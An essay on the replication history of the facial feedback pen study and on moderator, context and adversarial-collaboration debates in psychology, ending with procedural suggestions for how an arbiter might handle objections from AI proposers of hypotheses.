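*Inhibiting and facilitating conditions of the human smile* (Strack, Martin and Stepper, 1988) tested the facial feedback hypothesis, that people's facial expressions affect what they feel. Earlier experimenters had often told people to smile, so participants could guess what was expected of them. The researchers avoided this by asking 92 students to do various tasks with a pen, supposedly to study how people with injuries manage without their hands. Some students held the pen between their teeth, which produces something like a smile, and others held it between their lips, which prevents one. A third group used the hand they didn't normally write with. On a scale from 0 to 9, the teeth group rated a set of cartoons 5.14 for funniness on average, and the lips group rated them 4.32.

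The difference of 0.82 points became a textbook result, though the evidence for it was modest. Schimmack and Chen report that both experiments in the paper were significant only by a one-tailed test, which counts just the differences in the predicted direction.

Strack volunteered the study for replication in 2013, as he recalls in *From Data to Truth in Psychological Science* (2017). For *Registered Replication Report* (Wagenmakers, Beek and colleagues, 2016), 17 laboratories in eight countries followed a single protocol. Among the 1,894 people analyzed, the average difference was 0.03 points (95% confidence interval −0.11 to 0.16). Nine laboratories found a difference in the predicted direction and eight didn't, about what chance would produce if the pen had no effect. None found a difference as large as 0.82.

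The replication was strong evidence against the pen effect under the conditions it tested. Wagenmakers and colleagues did not extend the conclusion to facial feedback in general, since other methods might give better evidence. They also asked anyone who attributed the result to a moderator to show by experiment that it changed the effect.

### Objections after the result

The protocol spelled out how the replication differed from the original. The laboratories used a new selection of cartoons, gave instructions by video, and filmed participants to check how they held the pen. Strack had supplied materials and early comments but declined to review the final protocol. The expert who reviewed it in his place strongly recommended the camera, according to *Musings on Preregistration*, a Bayesian Spectacles blog post by Wagenmakers and Quentin Gronau.

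In a published reply that the post quotes, Strack objected that cartoons from the 1980s might not work the same way thirty years later. He added that many participants came from psychology departments and might have known about the study, and that the camera might have made people self-conscious and suppressed their emotional responses. Wagenmakers and Gronau answer that the new participants found the cartoons about as funny as the original participants had. They also point out that if the laboratories had left out the camera, Strack could have objected that nobody had checked how participants held the pens.

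To support the objection about psychology students, Strack compared 14 laboratories that he classed as using them with three that he classed as using other participants, and found a small effect only in the three. But the replication report's appendix suggests that he misclassified at least two laboratories. One in Trieste had only four psychology students among its 116 participants, and one in Amsterdam recruited communication students and then opened the study to students of every subject except psychology. Moving both into the group of three reduces that group's average difference from 0.24 points to 0.10. As with the birth signs in the aspirin trial, a boundary drawn after the result can look convincing until somebody checks which cases are on each side.

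The camera objection was better because its proposed cause was specific and could be tested by filming some participants and not others. The 17 laboratories' agreement was not evidence against it, because they had all filmed their participants.

Noah, Schul and Mayo (2018), in *When Both the Original Study and Its Failed Replication Are Correct*, ran that experiment on 200 people in Jerusalem and analysed data from 166. They told half the participants that a camera was recording them and used no camera for the other half. Without the camera, the teeth group's ratings were 0.83 points higher than the lips group's (p = 0.01), but with the camera the difference was 0.06 points.

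The experiment was too small to establish this apparent boundary. To show that the camera matters, researchers have to compare the two differences with each other, and Noah and colleagues had calculated that this would take more than 120 people in each of the four groups. They recruited about 50 per group, enough to look for the pen effect itself. The two differences were about 0.77 points apart, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.2 to 1.7, so the camera could have had no influence or about twice the influence it seemed to have.

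Noah and colleagues reported this comparison as marginally significant (p = 0.051, one-tailed). Wagenmakers and Gronau objected that it was the only analysis the team had specifically registered in advance, and that it was not significant by a two-tailed test. In a response printed below the post, Noah and colleagues defended the one-tailed test on the grounds that they had predicted the direction. They had also written in their paper that the comparison was "not critical" to their argument, which was about whether the effect exists without a camera. But the comparison is critical to a dispute about scope, because a proposer who limits a hypothesis to settings without a camera is claiming that the effect differs when a camera is present.

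### A test that both sides designed

In an adversarial collaboration, researchers who disagree design a test together and agree on what the results would mean before seeing the data. Coles, March and colleagues (2022), in *A multi-lab test of the facial feedback hypothesis*, brought together supporters of the hypothesis, critics and people with no strong view. The collaborators, who included Strack, first agreed on the conditions under which facial feedback should appear most reliably if it was real.

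Participants in 19 countries posed a happy face and a neutral one, and rated how happy they felt after each on a scale from 1 to 7. Nobody filmed them. Some copied a photograph of a smiling actor, some followed instructions to move particular facial muscles, and some held a pen in their mouths. Coles and colleagues kept 1,504 of the 3,878 participants in the main analysis. They excluded most of the others for showing any sign of having guessed the hypothesis.

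Copying a smile raised happiness by 0.49 points, and moving the muscles raised it by 0.40. Holding a pen in the mouth raised it by 0.04, with a confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.15. The team had predicted a similar effect in all three tasks, so the pen result counted against a prediction that supporters had helped to write. When the researchers relaxed the rules for including people, the pen's effect rose to 0.14 points and became clearly significant, but they had agreed beforehand to treat that analysis as a less stringent test.

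The pen task still differed from the original. People did it online, held each pose for five seconds, and rated their happiness instead of their amusement at cartoons. A determined defender of the 1988 result could object to any of these changes. Coles and colleagues mention another possibility, that gripping a pen also uses the muscles for biting. But the camera is now a less convincing excuse. Coles and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of 137 facial feedback studies, which found an effect whether or not researchers openly filmed people, and their own pen task produced little or no effect without a camera.

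| Study | People analysed | Difference made by the pen | What it did to the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 1988 | 92, in three groups | 0.82 (scale 0–9) | Suggested that a smile can increase amusement even when people don't know they are smiling |
| Replication, 2016 | 1,894, all filmed | 0.03 (scale 0–9) | Counted strongly against the pen effect, at least when people are filmed |
| Camera test, 2018 | 166, about half told they were being filmed | 0.83 without the camera, 0.06 with it (scale 0–9) | Made the camera a possible boundary but didn't establish it |
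| Joint test, 2022 | 1,504, none filmed | 0.04 (scale 1–7) | Weakened the camera explanation and supported facial feedback in other tasks |

Researchers are still adding boundaries to the facial feedback hypothesis. *Facial feedback on the perception and memory for emotional faces* reports an experiment in which people with a pen between their teeth rated happy faces more positively than people with a pen between their lips did, but the two groups' ratings of neutral and angry faces did not differ significantly. This might be a real limit on the effect or another pattern that disappears when tested on new people.

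### Whether context explains failed replications

An objector can always find some difference between two experiments. *Concerns About Replicability Across Two Crises in Social Psychology* (2025) notes that researchers in both the recent crisis and an earlier one acknowledged that nobody can perform the same study twice. Schimmack and Chen describe the danger of an argument comparing psychology to chemistry, where impure ingredients can ruin an experiment. If a study counts as pure only when it finds the predicted effect, no result can refute the prediction.

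Still, some findings surely do depend on context, and in 2016 Jay Van Bavel and colleagues tried to measure how much this mattered. The Reproducibility Project had repeated 100 psychology studies, and they had raters judge how much each study's topic was likely to depend on time, culture, place or population. Studies of more context-sensitive topics replicated less often (r = −0.23, p = 0.024). According to Science 2.0's *When it comes to replicating psychology studies good luck*, the link remained after they adjusted for effect size and statistical power.

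Inbar, in *The association between "contextual dependence" and replicability in psychology may be spurious*, replied that the raters' scores mostly reflected whether a study was in cognitive psychology or in social and personality psychology. Cognitive studies, on topics such as memory and attention, had lower context scores, and 53% of them replicated, compared with 28% of social and personality studies. Within each field, context scores had almost no correlation with replication (r = −0.04 and −0.08). Inbar compared the original result to finding that people with beards are taller without considering that most of them are men.

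Inbar's analysis doesn't show that context is irrelevant. Cognitive studies may replicate more often because their topics depend less on context, as Van Bavel and colleagues argued in response. But the two fields also differ in their methods, such as how often researchers test the same person under several conditions, and the data can't distinguish between these two explanations.

Van Bavel's team also found that replications did worse when the original authors had not endorsed them beforehand. Either the authors had spotted real faults in the designs, or they had been less willing to endorse tests of shaky findings. Charles Ebersole and colleagues tested this directly in Many Labs 5, a project published in 2020. They took ten replications whose designs the original authors had criticised in advance, revised the protocols with expert reviewers, and ran the old and new versions side by side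 in several laboratories. Meeting the objections made almost no difference on average. The typical correlation was 0.04 with the old protocols and 0.05 with the revised ones, compared with 0.37 in the original studies.

Many Labs 2, led by Richard Klein and published in 2018, measured how much results vary from place to place. It repeated 28 findings with 15,305 people, in 125 samples from 36 countries and territories, giving each experiment to about half of the samples. Fifteen findings replicated. Effect size varied significantly between samples for 11 of the 28, most of them among the strongest effects. Only one effect that averaged close to zero varied significantly. If hidden moderators explained most of the failures, the failed effects should have worked in some places and not in others, but nearly all of them were weak everywhere. Results also differed little between people who took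 part online and those who took part in a laboratory.

In *Replicator degrees of freedom allow publication of misleading failures to replicate*, Bryan, Yeager and O'Brien (2019) argue that others have read too much into results like those of Many Labs 2, because the projects compared arbitrarily chosen settings and few people would expect every difference in setting to matter. A comparison of countries can miss a moderator that varies between the people in each sample, and no comparison can detect a moderator that was the same everywhere, like the camera in the pen study. So Many Labs 2 makes "something about the setting must have been different" a poor default explanation, but it can't rule out a specific moderator that nobody varied.

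### A study that predicted where its effect would appear

David Yeager, one of those critics, had led a team that stated the limits of its experiment in advance. The National Study of Learning Mindsets, which he and his colleagues published in 2019, tested an online lesson, less than an hour long, which taught that people can develop their intellectual abilities. They drew a nationally representative sample of US public secondary schools and randomly assigned students at the start of ninth grade, aged about 14, to this lesson or another one. In their analysis plan, they predicted that the lesson would help students whose earlier grades were below the middle of their school's range, and that the benefit would depend on the school, including whether its students tended to take on difficult work.

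Among about 6,300 lower-achieving students, the lesson raised average grades by 0.10 points on a scale where an A is worth 4. The gain was larger in schools where comparison-group students chose harder mathematics problems when given the option. This difference is better evidence for a boundary than Strack's grouping of laboratories, because the researchers named the groups before analysing the outcomes.

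Declaring the groups didn't end the argument. In 2023, Brooke Macnamara and Alexander Burgoyne reviewed 63 studies of such lessons, covering 97,672 students, and found an average benefit of 0.05 standard deviations. The benefit was no longer significant after they corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results. Elizabeth Tipton, Yeager and others replied that an average over all students hides the effect in the groups the lessons are meant for. They have a point. Lower-achieving students in the national study gained about 0.11 standard deviations. If half of all students gain that much and the rest gain nothing, the average is about 0.055.

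But Macnamara and Burgoyne also looked for conditions that changed the effect and found no significant ones of theoretical interest, and the six studies they considered best had an average effect of only 0.02. Their review therefore casts doubt on the lessons in general but doesn't directly refute the narrower claim. The fair test would be another large trial in the groups that the national study identified. That study's advance predictions make clear which students and schools to include.

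### The record of adversarial collaboration

Adversarial collaborations have sometimes defined a claim's scope better than either side did at first. Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton reported in 2010 that day-to-day happiness stops rising above a certain income, while Matthew Killingsworth reported in 2021 that it keeps rising. Killingsworth and Kahneman then reanalysed Killingsworth's data together, with Barbara Mellers as a neutral third party. In 2023 they reported that happiness levels off only among roughly the least happy fifth of people, which in effect narrowed the scope of Kahneman's original claim. They concluded that the 2010 paper had overstated the pattern, and they explained why the 2021 paper had missed it.

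In 2025 the Cogitate Consortium published a test of two theories of consciousness, designed with help from supporters of both. Integrated information theory predicted synchronised activity in the back of the brain for as long as a person sees an image. Global neuronal workspace theory predicted a burst of activity towards the front when the image disappears. The researchers recorded the brain activity of 256 people. They didn't find the lasting synchronisation, and the burst was mostly absent. Some of each theory's other predictions were correct, and each theory's supporters continued to defend it.

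These cases and the facial feedback project are too few and too unusual to show how often the method works. People who agree to work with their critics may be more open to changing their minds than most. The method seems to make failures harder to dismiss, because supporters have already accepted the test as fair. It is much less reliable at persuading them to give up a theory.

### What applies to AI proposers

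Strack had stepped back from reviewing the replication before the other expert recommended the camera, and he published his objection to the camera after the result. An arbiter can prevent this by showing the proposer the final method and asking for objections as part of the admissibility procedure, before anyone runs the test. If the proposer raises no objection at that point, it has accepted the test. It should still be able to object later if the laboratory departs from the approved method, but not to anything the method included.

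If the proposer thinks of a new moderator after a failure, it can submit a narrower claim under the revision rule. The camera experiment suggests adding to that rule that, if the proposer says the moderator explains the failure, the new test should cover both sides of the boundary and include enough cases to compare them. Noah and colleagues would have needed at least 480 people for that comparison, more than twice as many as they recruited. A successful result on the favourable side alone would support the narrower hypothesis but wouldn't show that the original test had been unfair.

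Test designers need oversight too. Strack argues that it is easier to make an effect disappear than to produce it, because careless measurement is enough to hide it. Bryan and colleagues show that flexible choices about design and analysis make false failures easy to publish. A designer rewarded for defeating hypotheses has a reason to make such choices. The arbiter can ask the designer to show that the same setup detects a known effect. The joint test of facial feedback came close to doing this. The pen task did not change people's ratings, but the two other tasks did, so the scale was sensitive enough to register a change.

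The important difference between these disputes and those involving AI is speed. Strack published a few objections in 2016, and the test of one of them appeared in 2018. Coles and colleagues submitted their plan in early 2019 and published the results in late 2022. A language model could write a hundred plausible objections in an afternoon. A laboratory that tested one a month would need more than eight years to test them all. If all of them were wrong and each had a 5% chance of passing its test by luck, about five would pass.

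An arbiter therefore can't promise to investigate every objection before it records a failure. It should let the proposer choose one or two and test them with its own resources. Where tests need very few resources, as with programs and some simulations, the proposer could try many more, but the arbiter would have to account for how many were tried, as it does for repeated revisions.
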